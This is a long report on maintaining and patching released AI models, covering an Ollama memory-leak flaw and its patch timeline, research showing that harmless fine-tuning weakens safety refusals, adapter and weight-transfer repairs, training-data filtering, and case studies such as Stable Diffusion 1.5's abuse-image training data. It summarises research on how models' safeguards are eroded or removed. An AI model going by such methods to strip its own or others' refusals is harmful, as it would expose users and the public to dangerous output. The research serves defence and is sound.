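Four bits can represent only 16 values. A conversion program therefore divides the weights into small blocks, chooses a scale for each block and stores each weight as one of 16 steps on that scale. Suppose the steps are 0.05 apart and start at zero. A weight of 0.31 becomes step six, which the runtime reads as 0.30. If the developer later changes the original weight to 0.42, the converted copy still contains step six.

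Ollama can do this conversion itself. Cyera explains that it writes a new file with its own header and converted numbers. The copy would still work if the owner deleted the original. Correcting the copy means replacing the whole file, which is 4.9 gigabytes for the 4-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B on the list that Hou and colleagues reproduce.

SentinelLABS warns that relying so heavily on a few formats and model families could expose many machines to the same flaw at once. It could also make repair easier, since corrected copies of a few popular files would fix a large share of hosts, provided their owners downloaded them.

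### A runtime fix that few people knew they needed

The Ollama memory leak, CVE-2026-7482, shows how users can miss a fix that the maintainers have released. Ollama's release notes for version 0.17.1, reproduced in *Update dependency ollama/ollama to v0.24.0*, list support for new models, better use of memory and more access to web search, but do not mention a security fix. The public title of the code change, given in MITRE's entry, was "ggml: ensure tensor size is valid". A security specialist might have recognised this as a serious repair, but most users would not.

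| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 or 25 February | Ollama releases version 0.17.1 with the fix |
| 2 March | Cyera asks MITRE for an identifier |
| 26 April | Still without one, Cyera turns to Echo, another organisation that can assign identifiers |
| 28 April | Echo assigns CVE-2026-7482 |
| 1 to 4 May | The public catalogue entry appears |
| 2 May | Cyera publishes its technical account |

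The sources' dates differ by a few days. *Three Ollama CVEs in One Week* (Hartmann, 2026) dates the release to 24 February, but Cyera's timeline says Ollama shared the proposed fix on 25 February. MITRE's record shows the identifier reserved on 30 April and published on 4 May, while Cyera gives 28 April and 1 May. Cyera's timeline also has an entry for 29 February 2026, although 2026 is not a leap year.

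These discrepancies hardly change the main interval. For about two months, the fix was public but, as Hartmann points out, scanners that rely on the catalogue could not detect the flaw. Anyone who studied Ollama's code changes during that time could have identified it.

Part of the delay was outside Ollama's control. Its maintainers asked Cyera to request the identifier, and MITRE had not resolved the request after eight weeks. But Ollama could have added a line to its release notes on the first day.

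According to the notes for Ollama 0.17.4, version 0.17.1 would not update to it automatically, so users who had installed 0.17.1 had to download Ollama again. They were protected against the memory leak but could miss later fixes, including one for the updater itself.

CERT Polska (2026) published two flaws in Ollama's Windows updater on 29 April and listed versions 0.12.10 through 0.17.5 as vulnerable. Hartmann considered every later version up to 0.23.2 vulnerable too, so anyone relying on CERT Polska's range would have wrongly treated those versions as safe. Ollama's maintainers merged a fix on 11 May. The release notes for 0.23.3 list it as "app: harden update flows", again without mentioning a vulnerability.

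Ollama was still being maintained, so abandonment does not explain these findings. Releasebot's *Ollama Release Notes* (2026) lists version 0.40.17 as released on 10 November. But frequent releases don't guarantee that maintainers deal with every report. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Ollama downloadBlob Improper Validation of Array Index Denial-of-Service Vulnerability* (2026) describes a flaw that lets an attacker disrupt a server. Zero Day Initiative reported the flaw to Ollama in May 2025 and published it in July 2026 with the label "0Day", which is normally used for flaws that have no fix.

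Maintainers can also reject a protection that outsiders have built. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) reports that a contributor offered working code for password protection in 2024, but Ollama's founder declined it and recommended controlling access with a separate program in front of Ollama. That works if owners set it up, but LeakIX found 12,269 servers open to anyone. Password protection would stop most strangers from reaching flaws such as the memory leak, though it would not repair them.

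### How many servers remain unpatched

Since the disclosure, no one seems to have published a count of servers still running versions older than 0.17.1. Cyera's estimate of 300,000 covers servers exposed to the internet, whether or not they had the fix, and even the number of exposed servers is uncertain.

| Count | When | Ollama servers |
|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues, listed by a search engine | April 2025 | 155,423 |
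| Hou and colleagues, answered requests | 2025 | 22,831 |
| SentinelLABS, seen at least once | 2025 | 175,108 |
| LeakIX, open without a password | February 2026 | 12,269 |
| Cyera, estimated as exposed | May 2026 | About 300,000 |

Much of the difference depends on what the researchers counted. Hou and colleagues started with a search engine's list, but only about 15% of the servers on it answered their requests. In a smaller test, more than half of the apparent answers were generic replies, possibly from placeholders or defences against scanning. If 15% of Cyera's 300,000 servers answered, the count would be about 45,000. Cyera may have used a stricter count, so this only roughly illustrates how far the number could fall.

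The best clue to how long flaws remain comes from a serious Ollama flaw catalogued in 2024. In February 2026, LeakIX found that roughly 1,000 of its 12,269 open servers, or 8%, were still vulnerable to it. The other 92% had not necessarily been updated, because a server set up in 2025 would normally have started with a fixed version. If 1,000 old servers were never updated and owners set up 11,000 new ones with the fix, the vulnerable share would fall from 100% to about 8% without anyone installing an update.

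Scans also miss most machines that people keep off the public internet. Cyera writes that Ollama accepts outside connections by default, but SentinelLABS and Hartmann both say it accepts connections only from its own machine unless the owner changes a setting. If SentinelLABS and Hartmann are right, most exposed servers belong to people who changed that setting, and who may not update as often as other users. A company's server behind a firewall might be years out of date and never appear in a scan. It would also be harder to attack through the memory leak, because the attacker would first need to get into the company's network.

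### Fixing the runtime and fixing the model

A runtime update is easier to install than replacement weights for several models. One new version of Ollama fixes the memory leak regardless of which models are on the machine. If several models had faulty weights, the owner would have to replace each one separately. In the SentinelLABS scan, 1.46% of hosts had 20 or more models.

It is also easier to check whether someone has installed a fix to the runtime than a fix to a model. A scanner can compare Ollama's version number with the first fixed version, but models usually lack version numbers. Ollama's model list does include each model's digest (a code calculated from its files) and the time when the local copy last changed. If a developer published a corrected model, researchers could count each month how many hosts still had the old digest. This would directly measure uptake of the fix, at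 least on exposed machines.

Some corrections to a model reach users through the runtime. Ollama 0.20.6 included Google's fixes for how Gemma 4 uses outside tools, so users received them by updating Ollama. Version 0.17.5 addressed a fault that made Qwen3.5 models repeat themselves, but according to its release notes, users might also need to download the models again. These were not safety fixes, but a safety fix to a template or setting could spread in the same ways. An updated runtime cannot replace faulty weights already on a user's disk.

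Runtimes are ordinary software, so the evidence about slow updates and departing maintainers applies directly to them, though not to weights. People kept downloading vulnerable versions of Log4j for years after Log4Shell, and something similar could happen with Ollama.

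## Experiments on whether safety fixes survive changes to a model

A fix that reaches a derived model can still weaken when someone changes the weights again. Researchers can measure this by testing a model before and after a change. Most experiments have tested the safety training that a model had at release rather than a later fix. A later fix would probably weaken in a similar way, because developers would usually make it with the same kind of training.

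### How harmless training weakens safety

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to make the answers in a new set of examples more likely. If the examples are recipes or customer-service replies, the training does not reward the model for continuing to refuse dangerous requests.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) provided the best-known early evidence in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned two models on Alpaca and Dolly, popular collections of ordinary instructions, then gave the models 330 harmful requests. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table shows the share of answers that scored 5.

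| Model and training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat, Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |

The safety training weakened but did not disappear, since most answers still scored below the maximum for harmfulness. Mixing 250 examples of refusals into the Alpaca data cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of maximum-score answers from 31.8% to 21.8%, and using 1,000 examples did no better. People can also remove an open-weight model's safeguards on purpose, and no known method reliably prevents this.

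Newer measurements confirm the effect but suggest that automatic tests exaggerate it. In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, a small multilingual model, on 1,800 harmless examples in English, Korean and Chinese. They then gave it 291 harmful requests in each language and used another AI model to flag unsafe answers. The share of Korean answers flagged as unsafe rose from 5.2% to 17.9%, but they detected no change in English. A company that tested its model only in English could therefore miss the damage. The Korean rate still rose to about 18% when they left Korean out of the training data.

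Four people then read Korean answers from one training run without knowing which version of the model had written them. Three native speakers from outside the team found increases of 6.0, 9.6 and 10.4 percentage points, compared with 14.1 for the automatic test. The fourth reader, one of the researchers, found none. The automatic test also flagged more answers to harmless questions after fine-tuning, so its result was probably due in part to a change in style.

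When Nikkumbh and colleagues trained the model to summarise news, its summaries improved, but the flagged share of its Korean answers rose by 4.5 points. The loss of safety was therefore not just a sign of botched training.

How much safety a model loses seems to depend on the examples used to fine-tune it. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) reports that safeguards last better when the original safety training data was unlike the later fine-tuning data. Developers can make little use of this because they don't know what data their users will train on. In audio models, *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that the success rate of attacks rose from single digits to as much as 87.12% after fine-tuning on harmless recordings. Those recordings were specially selected, so the result is a poor guide to ordinary use.

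Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) found in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* that seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning setup produced surprisingly different safety scores. Testing a model once before fine-tuning and once after may therefore not be enough to tell whether a safety fix has survived.

### A patch for models that others have fine-tuned

The original developer can't easily repair this kind of damage, because it is in the derived model, not the released weights. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that whoever did the fine-tuning is usually best placed to measure and repair it. That person can repeat the training with added protection for the model's refusals, but this requires the original training data. If that person has lost interest, others need a repair that works without the data.

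Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested such a repair on models that other people had published. In January 2026 they searched Hugging Face for the most frequently adapted models with 1–2 billion parameters. They collected 2,688 models derived from four of these and searched their descriptions for terms about fine-tuning and safety, which left about 1,300. They then used a language model to check how well each description documented the model's task, training method, data and safety, and picked a varied selection by hand from the better-documented ones.

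The main study covers eight models related to Meta's Llama 3.2 1B and four derived from Alibaba's Qwen3 1.7B. The researchers did not choose the models at random and deliberately included some unsafe ones, such as a model whose maker had removed its refusals.

On average, the eight Llama models scored 4.9 points out of 100 lower on safety than Meta's own safety-trained version. This probably overstates the harm done by fine-tuning. One of the eight is Meta's base model, from before the company trained it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Two others differ from the safety-trained version by 18.3% in the layer the researchers measured, exactly as much as the base model does, so their makers probably also started from the base model, which had no safety training to lose. The remaining five models scored only 0.9 points lower on average.

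The test may also have missed some damage, since the model altered to remove its refusals scored only 1.9 points below Meta's version. All the models ran with an instruction to refuse unsafe requests, which may have made the weaker ones look safer than they would be in normal use.

The Qwen models were slightly safer on average than the original, but individual results varied widely. A coding model lost 13.5 points, while a model trained to use software tools gained 18.5 but also refused many more harmless requests.

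To make the patch, Han and Takahashi gave harmful and harmless prompts to the original safety-trained model and recorded the numbers passing through its layers. They averaged the numbers for each group and subtracted one average from the other. The result roughly captures how the model's internal state differs between harmful and harmless requests. They turned this difference into a small adapter that strengthens the same response in a derived model. Making the adapter required no training and took one or two minutes on a single older chip, and one adapter could serve every model in the family.

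The table gives average scores for the version of the patch that the researchers emphasise. Higher is better in every row.

| | Original | Derived models | With the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.2 1B** | | | |
| Refusing harmful requests | 55.8 | 50.9 | 59.3 |
| Refusing to help with cyberattacks | 61.0 | 56.1 | 59.1 |
| Answering harmless requests | 27.4 | 30.0 | 27.9 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 16.9 | 7.3 | 7.3 |
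| **Qwen3 1.7B** | | | |
| Refusing harmful requests | 64.0 | 64.7 | 68.2 |
| Refusing to help with cyberattacks | 62.3 | 60.1 | 69.0 |
| Answering harmless requests | 46.4 | 26.3 | 24.4 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 31.2 | 22.0 | 22.6 |

The patched models refused harmful requests more often than the originals did, so the patch went beyond restoring what they had lost and made them more cautious in general. Their scores on answering harmless requests fell by about two points, and three of the eight Llama models ended up with a lower overall score than before. Four models derived from Qwen3.5 27B had larger losses, dropping 7.6 points on harmless requests and 2.5 on knowledge and reasoning. Because the patch strengthens responses that the original already has, it probably wouldn't help with a fault that the original shares.

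These gains are uncertain. Three AI models judged the answers by majority vote, and all three agreed on only 22.4% of them. For the small models, relying on a single judge could turn the safety gain into a loss. No human checked a sample of the judgements. The researchers built the patch with some prompts and tested it with others from the same benchmarks, so it may work less well on requests unlike those in the benchmarks.

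Han and Takahashi expect the people who deploy a model to install the patch. A company, an outside auditor or a compliance team would identify the model's family, load the matching adapter and offer the model to users. This takes little work and doesn't depend on the original developer or the maker of the derived model, but someone has to make and publish an adapter for each family. For high-stakes uses, Han and Takahashi also want the deployer to test the model with and without the patch, which takes much more effort than loading the patch.

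### Moving a derived model onto a corrected original

Suppose that a developer corrects the original weights after other people have fine-tuned the faulty version. They could repeat their fine-tuning on the corrected weights, but this takes computing power and the old training data. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, tested a shortcut, which is to subtract the old base model from the old fine-tuned model and add the difference to the new base:

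**m_t′ ≈ m_t + (m_s′ − m_s)**

Here m_s is the old base and m_s′ is the model that someone fine-tuned from it. The new base is m_t, and m_t′ is the model that fine-tuning the new base would have produced. The calculation treats every weight separately. Here is an invented model with only three weights:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old base | 0.20 | −0.50 | 0.90 |
| Old fine-tuned model | 0.30 | −0.50 | 0.70 |
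| Difference | +0.10 | 0 | −0.20 |
| New base | 0.25 | −0.40 | 0.80 |
| New base plus difference | 0.35 | −0.40 | 0.60 |

Lin and colleagues took the difference in weights between the Llama 3.0 8B base model and Meta's instruction-following version of it, and added it to the Llama 3.1 8B base model. The score on a test of following instructions rose from 36.4 to 83.3, slightly above the 80.5 of Meta's own instruction-following version of 3.1. But on a test of difficult mathematics, the combined model scored 29.9 and Meta's version scored 50.3. The transfer carried over what the old fine-tuning had taught, but not the improvements Meta had since made to its training.

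Their experiment with languages more closely resembles the situation of someone who has adapted a model. They fine-tuned the instruction-following version of Llama 3.0 on Turkish and applied the resulting weight changes to the 3.1 version. This raised the score on a Turkish knowledge test from 27.7 to 43.2, matching the original Turkish model. The method also helped in Malagasy, but the Sinhala score fell slightly, from 33.0 to 32.3.

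Transferring fine-tuning changes from one model to another works best when the two base models are similar. Lin and colleagues tested this with snapshots saved during the training of the model OLMo 2. Transferring mathematical fine-tuning between two late snapshots gave 77.1% accuracy, compared with 75.5% for fine-tuning the final one directly. But when they added the fine-tuning changes from a very early snapshot to the final one, accuracy fell from 65.5% to 19.6%.

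This method could work well for safety fixes, because further training to correct one fault would probably change the weights less than a new version of Llama does. The changes can also be added in either order. In the invented example, the correction to the base is +0.05, +0.10 and −0.10, and adding it to the old fine-tuned model gives the same final weights. A developer could therefore publish the correction as a file for people to add to their own models. A volunteer could use it to update a derived model that its maker had abandoned, without needing the training data.

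The main tests by Lin and colleagues covered knowledge, reasoning and instruction following, not safety, so they don't show whether a safety fix would still work after fine-tuning is transferred to the new base. If fine-tuning had weakened the model's refusals, transferring the difference in weights would carry that damage over too. Fine-tuning and the fix might also change some of the same weights in opposite directions and partly cancel out. If the developer had to train a new model from scratch to remove dangerous knowledge, the new weights would probably be too different for the transfer to work.

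When the fine-tuning is stored as an adapter, the equivalent shortcut is to load the old adapter with the new base model. This can fail badly even between successive versions of a model. In *Adapt Once, Thrive with Updates*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained a mathematics adapter on Qwen2 7B. With it, the model scored 81.0% on a test of school-level problems, but Qwen2.5 7B scored only 40.0% with the same adapter. A coding adapter improved after the same move, so a maker would have to test each one.

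Gu and colleagues found that updates had mostly changed the layers thought to store a model's knowledge. They therefore switched off random parts of those layers while training the adapter, so that it would depend less on them. An adapter trained this way scored 84.6% when moved to Qwen2.5, almost matching the 84.9% of one trained on Qwen2.5 from the start. Developers have to use this method when they first train an adapter, so it can't help the many adapters already published. The tests covered mathematics, programming and common sense, so they don't show whether a safety fix in the new base model would survive once someone loads the adapter.

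### Filtering the training data before release

In all these experiments, the researchers applied the repairs themselves, so they could measure how well a repair works once installed but not how many people would install it. Software projects rarely replace the models they use, and Fraser and colleagues think most well-meaning developers don't know that fine-tuning has made their models less safe. Developers who don't know this would have no reason to look for a patch.

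Developers can depend less on later repairs if they keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some of them on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. They first searched every document for a list of suspicious terms. The strictest filter removed any document that contained at least two of these terms, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. A milder version used a small AI model to recheck some of the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

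The researchers then tested the models with biology questions that could be relevant to weapons but are not dangerous in themselves. When the models had to judge each possible answer separately, those trained on filtered data did no better than chance. The filtering did not noticeably reduce their general abilities.

This protection also survived harmless fine-tuning, as further training on Wikipedia text did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the dangerous topics. O'Brien and colleagues compared this with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to disrupt its own processing of harmful material. That protection failed rapidly under the same training. The filtered models even withstood 10,000 steps of training on the removed subject, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had resisted.

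However, filtering removes knowledge without teaching a model to refuse. The filtered models could still use a passage containing the answer when the researchers included it in the prompt, so a model connected to a search engine might find what its developer had left out. Filtering also seems to do little against behaviour that needs no special knowledge, such as writing abusive text. The researchers tested fairly small models that they had not trained as chatbots, so larger commercial models may behave differently. In *Second Key Update*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) describe filtering as more robust than other safeguards for open weights, but conclude that such methods overall "remain immature".

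A developer also has to decide before training what to filter out, so filtering gives no protection against a subject that the developer recognises as dangerous only after release.

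## Who looked after released models in practice

It is hard to tell who maintains a model from counts of commits and servers. Four well-known models have public records detailed enough to follow: Stable Diffusion 1.5, which generates images; XTTS-v2, which imitates voices; Whisper-large-v2, which transcribes speech; and Geneformer, which analyses gene activity. These cases can't show how common each outcome is, because all four models were unusually popular and maintenance of most neglected models ends without anyone noticing.

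### Stable Diffusion 1.5

Several organisations contributed to Stable Diffusion 1.5, which the American company Runway published in October 2022. According to *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials*, a 2024 case study by the child-protection nonprofit Thorn, Runway built on earlier work with a research group in Munich, and Stability AI provided the computing power. The training images came from LAION-5B, an index of about 5 billion online images and captions compiled by the nonprofit LAION.

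It was unclear who was responsible for Stable Diffusion 1.5. In a discussion titled *Legal issue(s)*, Hugging Face reported that Stability AI had asked it to remove the model, calling it a leak of Stability AI's intellectual property. Stability AI later withdrew the request, and by 2024 it was stressing that it had neither released nor maintained the model.

In December 2023, Thiel reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that LAION-5B contained many hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse. Thiel's team mostly compared digital fingerprints of the images with databases kept by child-protection organisations, so the researchers did not have to view them. The news site 404 Media reported 3,226 suspected images, of which outside organisations had confirmed 1,008.

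LAION withdrew the index immediately. Eight months later it released a new version with more than 2,000 of the links removed, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. This fixed the index for future models, but Runway had already trained version 1.5 on the old one, and removing the links did not change that model's weights.

Thorn wanted hosting sites to remove the model and restore it only after someone had rebuilt it without the abuse images. That would have been expensive but feasible for a company. The model card for the first generation of Stable Diffusion lists 256 chips and 150,000 chip-hours, or about 24 days of training. Thorn considers removing the abuse images necessary but not sufficient, because a model may combine what it has learned from legal adult images and ordinary pictures of children. Stability AI said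 it had filtered the training data for its later models, but this did not change version 1.5.

The developers had also supplied the model with a filter that compares each finished image with a hidden list of forbidden concepts. The filter is separate from the weights, so people can run the model without it.

Without a repair, the remaining option was to withdraw the model. When the report came out, Thiel told reporters that legitimate platforms could stop offering the older Stable Diffusion for download, according to PBS's *Study shows AI image generators are being trained on explicit photos*. Version 1.5 stayed on Hugging Face for another eight months. People and programs downloaded it more than 6 million times in one month in the summer of 2024, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). David Evan Harris and David Willner, who wrote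 the article, had asked Hugging Face and Runway why the model was still there. Runway removed it on 29 August, within days of hearing from Harris.

Runway called this a planned retirement of research models and code that "have not been actively maintained". The timing suggests that the questions played a part in the decision, but Runway did not say so. Hugging Face said only that it was not the one that removed the model.

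### The copies that remained

By 7 September, nine days after the removal, an account with one member and no connection to Runway had a copy on Hugging Face. Snapshots of the *SD v1.5* page from January, April and November 2025 show the copy's download figures. The page does not label them, but Hugging Face normally shows downloads for the previous month.

| Repository | When | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
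| Runway's original | Summer 2024 | Over 6 million |
| The unaffiliated copy | January 2025 | 2.98 million |
| The unaffiliated copy | April 2025 | 3.77 million |
| The unaffiliated copy | November 2025 | 2.36 million |

Withdrawal may have reduced the model's use, but some of the fall would have happened anyway as better image generators came out. The figures also include automatic downloads by software and leave out every other copy. One volunteer account's copy was soon being downloaded about half as often as the original had been.

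Other people kept copies for their own reasons. Comfy-Org, which develops a runtime for image models, published an exact duplicate of Runway's file. Its page, *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, describes the model as several generations out of date and useful for testing old systems. At least one user copied that archive, and the second copy was still online in July 2026. When a user asked in the forum thread *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404* why Runway's page no longer worked, a reply recommended the unaffiliated copy. Civitai, another hosting site, also kept the model and hundreds of derived versions. It told Harris and Willner that it did not know what the training data contained and would act only on evidence of misuse.

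People who find one of these copies may never learn about the problem. Another user re-uploaded a version of the copy's model card, *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, which was online in August 2026. The card describes the original as deprecated and warns that LAION-5B contains adult material, but does not mention the abuse images.

Even rebuilding the original model might have helped little, because Thorn found that offenders mostly used derived models, which hobbyists and informal groups had made by training version 1.5 further. These developers would have had to redo their work on the new weights. Thorn had not interviewed any of them but had the impression that many doubted either the harm or the value of the proposed precautions. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) reports that many older models trained without such filtering are still easy to get.

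One security improvement did get into the original repository and outlast it. Pull request 61 on Runway's *stable-diffusion-v1-5* page added files in safetensors, the safer alternative to pickle. The unaffiliated copy's card offers both of its main weight files in safetensors. But an October 2024 card for a related image-editing model, *Stable Diffusion Inpainting model card*, still links to a file in the older checkpoint format, which normally uses pickle.

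Conversion protects the user's computer and leaves the weights the same, so it doesn't affect what images the model can produce. The person making the copy therefore had no reason to undo the improvement.

### XTTS-v2 after its company closed

The company Coqui published XTTS-v2 with separate terms for the code and the weights. Anyone could reuse the code, even in a commercial product, but the weights were free only for non-commercial use, and businesses had to buy an annual licence. Coqui then closed around the end of 2023.

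On 4 January 2024, a user opened a GitHub thread, *XTTS License After Shutdown* (2024), to ask for a more permissive licence on the weights. A member of Coqui's team refused because the change would be unfair to customers who had paid. They added that new customers probably could not buy a licence and that "noone" would own the rights after the shutdown. The claim about ownership may not be legally exact, since a company's rights normally pass to someone when it closes. About a year later, people were still asking in the thread where they could buy a licence.

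One paying customer said abandonment was worse for them than free release, because they had spent money and working hours building XTTS into a product. Another developer said a better model would not solve the problem for everyone, because users who had created custom voices could not move them to a different model and keep them sounding the same.

Idiap, a Swiss research institute, took over the code. It had created its own fork on 31 October 2023, about two months before Coqui closed, according to Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source projects. By May 2026, Idiap's *coqui-ai-TTS* supported Python 3.14, which came out nearly two years after the closure, and could still load XTTS-v2. Idiap's *Releases* page includes repairs to the XTTS code, such as a correction to how the program handles its voices folder. The fork is good evidence of continued upkeep, but because these repairs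 are ordinary bug fixes, it is weak evidence about safety fixes.

The fork's maintainer pointed out in the thread that the fork could not change the licence on the weights. Other participants thought the only way round this was to train a new model from scratch, which they expected to be very expensive. One developer said their project might try this after finishing its own speech model.

Coqui's software was among the minority of projects that find a new maintainer, but the weights seem to have stayed as Coqui left them. If someone found a new way to misuse XTTS-v2, Idiap could change the software that runs it, for instance by adding a check before it copies a voice, but users could avoid the check by running older code. Correcting the weights would take suitable training data and computing power, and businesses still couldn't buy a licence for the result.

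*Add inactivity status to readme* proposed putting a warning at the top of the original Coqui project's GitHub page. The change had not been merged by August 2025, when a check recorded by Ecosyste.ms still showed the commit before it as the latest and found no activity in the previous 90 days. Perhaps nobody with access was left to accept it. As with abandoned npm packages, the lack of an announcement that the project had ended probably slowed users' move to a replacement, Idiap's version.

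Idiap also had to publish its version under a new package name, so programs that install Coqui's package do not switch to the fork until a developer edits their dependencies. One developer pointed a project for Indian languages to the fork in November 2024, more than ten months after the shutdown.

### Whisper and Geneformer

Choksi and colleagues closely examined a few long-active models, including Whisper-large-v2 and Geneformer. OpenAI released Whisper-large-v2 under a permissive licence without the training data or code. One Hugging Face employee wrote 29% of the comments on the model's page, more than anyone else. The employee answered technical questions and directed people to documentation.

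This helps people run the model, and someone in that job could also report or fix faults in Hugging Face's own software. Only OpenAI could correct a fault in the official weights, though outsiders could publish a corrected version under another name.

Hugging Face probably has a commercial reason to provide this help, since people who can get a popular model working are more likely to keep using its site. But much of the support came from one person, who could easily stop after changing jobs.

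Geneformer's maintainer represents a consortium of researchers. Users asked for missing code and for the original version of a dataset that the consortium had published only in processed form, and the maintainer answered each request. Outsiders also proposed substantial technical changes, which is unusual on Hugging Face.

Several things may explain the difference. Geneformer's training process is open and its licence allows any use. Choksi and colleagues found this combination in only one of the most persistently discussed models they examined. Geneformer's users include scientists who need to reproduce results and can write the code to do so. The model card links to a paper in *Nature*, so the consortium's scientific reputation depends partly on the model working.

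One example is not enough to distinguish between these explanations. Openness alone does not guarantee contributors. Choksi and colleagues do not report that anyone outside the consortium changed the weights, so the contributions may have improved only the surrounding code. Their data end in December 2024, and the upkeep of either model may have changed since.

### What hosting sites did

Unlike volunteers and research institutes, a hosting site can block a model without its owner's consent. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) describes an early case on Hugging Face. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained a language model on posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, which is known for far-right hate. He had the model post there more than 30,000 times and uploaded it to Hugging Face as GPT-4chan.

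Three days after the upload, Hugging Face's chief executive said the model could stay if Kilcher added warnings and turned off the features that made it easy to try. Staff later decided to block it completely. They had to improvise because the company did not yet have a content policy for such a case.

Hugging Face was more cautious about blocking Stable Diffusion 1.5 than GPT-4chan. When Harris and Willner asked why it still hosted the model, a spokesperson pointed to the site's safety tools and recommended Safe Stable Diffusion, which suppresses inappropriate images. Stable Diffusion 1.5 had many legitimate users, so blocking it would have disrupted far more people's work than blocking GPT-4chan did. After Thorn reported a dataset that appeared to be another copy of LAION-5B, Hugging Face did disable it.

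Removal is also an ongoing task because people re-upload models. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports that deepfake makers archived more than 5,000 models and re-uploaded them to Hugging Face, in violation of its rules on sexual content. Some remained available for nearly five months despite repeated removal requests.

Companies told Thorn that they often did not know which models had been trained on abuse images and lacked the tools to check at scale. Thorn adds that hosting sites have a financial incentive to keep offering models, while checking them costs money. Bad publicity can outweigh these financial concerns, as it may have done for Runway, but only for organisations that care about their reputation, and the owner of an anonymous account has less to lose.

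### What each kind of maintainer can fix

The reasons in this table are partly inferences from these cases and from what software maintainers have told researchers.

| Maintainer | What it can usually fix | Why it might continue | Why it might stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Everything, including official weights and licence terms | Its reputation, or customers who use the model | A newer model needs the staff and chips, or the company closes |
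| Hosting site | Warnings and file formats; it can also remove the model | Visitors and public trust | Checking is expensive and removal annoys users |
| Runtime project | The code and templates used to run the model | Its users want old models to keep working | Supporting old models takes too much time |
| Research institute | Surrounding code, and weights if it has data and chips | Its own research uses the model | Funding ends or the researcher leaves |
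| Volunteer | Templates, converted copies and small adapters | Personal use or interest | A new job, lost interest or no access |
| Company using the model | Its own copy, and new training if it can afford it | The money it has already invested | Switching becomes cheaper than repair |

In these cases, the people with the most reason to want a repair often could not make it. Coqui's customers had products that depended on XTTS-v2, but they had no right to relicense the model and no training data. Coqui had the rights and the knowledge but was closing. Runway could at least have tried to retrain Stable Diffusion 1.5, but it had already stopped maintaining the model.

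A business that repairs a model may keep the repair to itself. Suppose a company trains its copy of an old speech model to refuse to imitate public figures. Publishing the new weights would mean writing documentation and answering other people's questions, and might help competitors. If the company kept the weights private, its customers would be safer, but other copies of the model would still lack the fix.

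Organisations that keep a model available can have different aims from those that want to make it safer. Comfy-Org's archive is useful for testing because its main file is identical to the one Runway published, so correcting the weights would defeat its purpose. Someone who sees a recent upload from an active organisation could mistake such preservation for maintenance.

Before leaving a project, a developer can make it easier for others to take over. Coqui's open licence let Idiap continue the code without asking permission. Coqui could also have relicensed the weights, published the training data it had the right to share, and given Idiap access to the original repository. Idiap could then have posted the warning itself and would have had a better chance of correcting the model, though someone would still have had to pay for the training.

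## Who is obliged to keep fixing a released model

The organisations that looked after Stable Diffusion 1.5 and XTTS-v2 mostly did so because it suited them. European law will soon require many companies, mainly those that sell products, to keep publishing security fixes for years. It is unclear whether this duty covers a developer who only publishes weights.

### Five years of fixes for commercial products

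The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) applies to "products with digital elements", meaning hardware or software that connects to a device or network and is supplied commercially in the EU, even free of charge. The manufacturer must deal with security flaws for as long as people are likely to use the product, and for at least five years unless the product's expected life is shorter.

The main duties start on 11 December 2027. A company that launches a dictation app in January 2028 would have to fix security flaws until at least January 2033, and an update released in December 2032 would have to stay available until December 2042. Buyers must be able to see the month and year when support ends. Where technically feasible, the app must notify users when that date arrives.

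If the app contains a speech model that someone else trained, the company is responsible for that component too. *AI in every product*, an article by the law firm CMS, explains that a business that builds an AI model into a product and sells it under its own name counts as the manufacturer, even if the model is open-source. If the model's developer has closed, the company would have to repair the flaw, work around it in the surrounding software or replace the model. The duty can therefore fall on a company with no training data and no right to change the weights, which was the position of Coqui's customers.

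The Act also requires a manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component to report it to the component's maintainer and share any fix it has developed. But the manufacturer does not have to send the fix to everyone else who uses the component, so this requirement does little good if the maintainer is no longer active. A manufacturer that can't meet its duties because it is about to close must warn the authorities and, as far as possible, its users.

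The Act lets a manufacturer that has released a substantially modified version of its software fix only the latest version, provided that existing users can get it free and without paying extra to adapt their hardware or software. Model developers already tend to put improvements into a successor. If the Act applied to them, this might be allowed for a successor of the same size, but probably not for one that needed more expensive chips.

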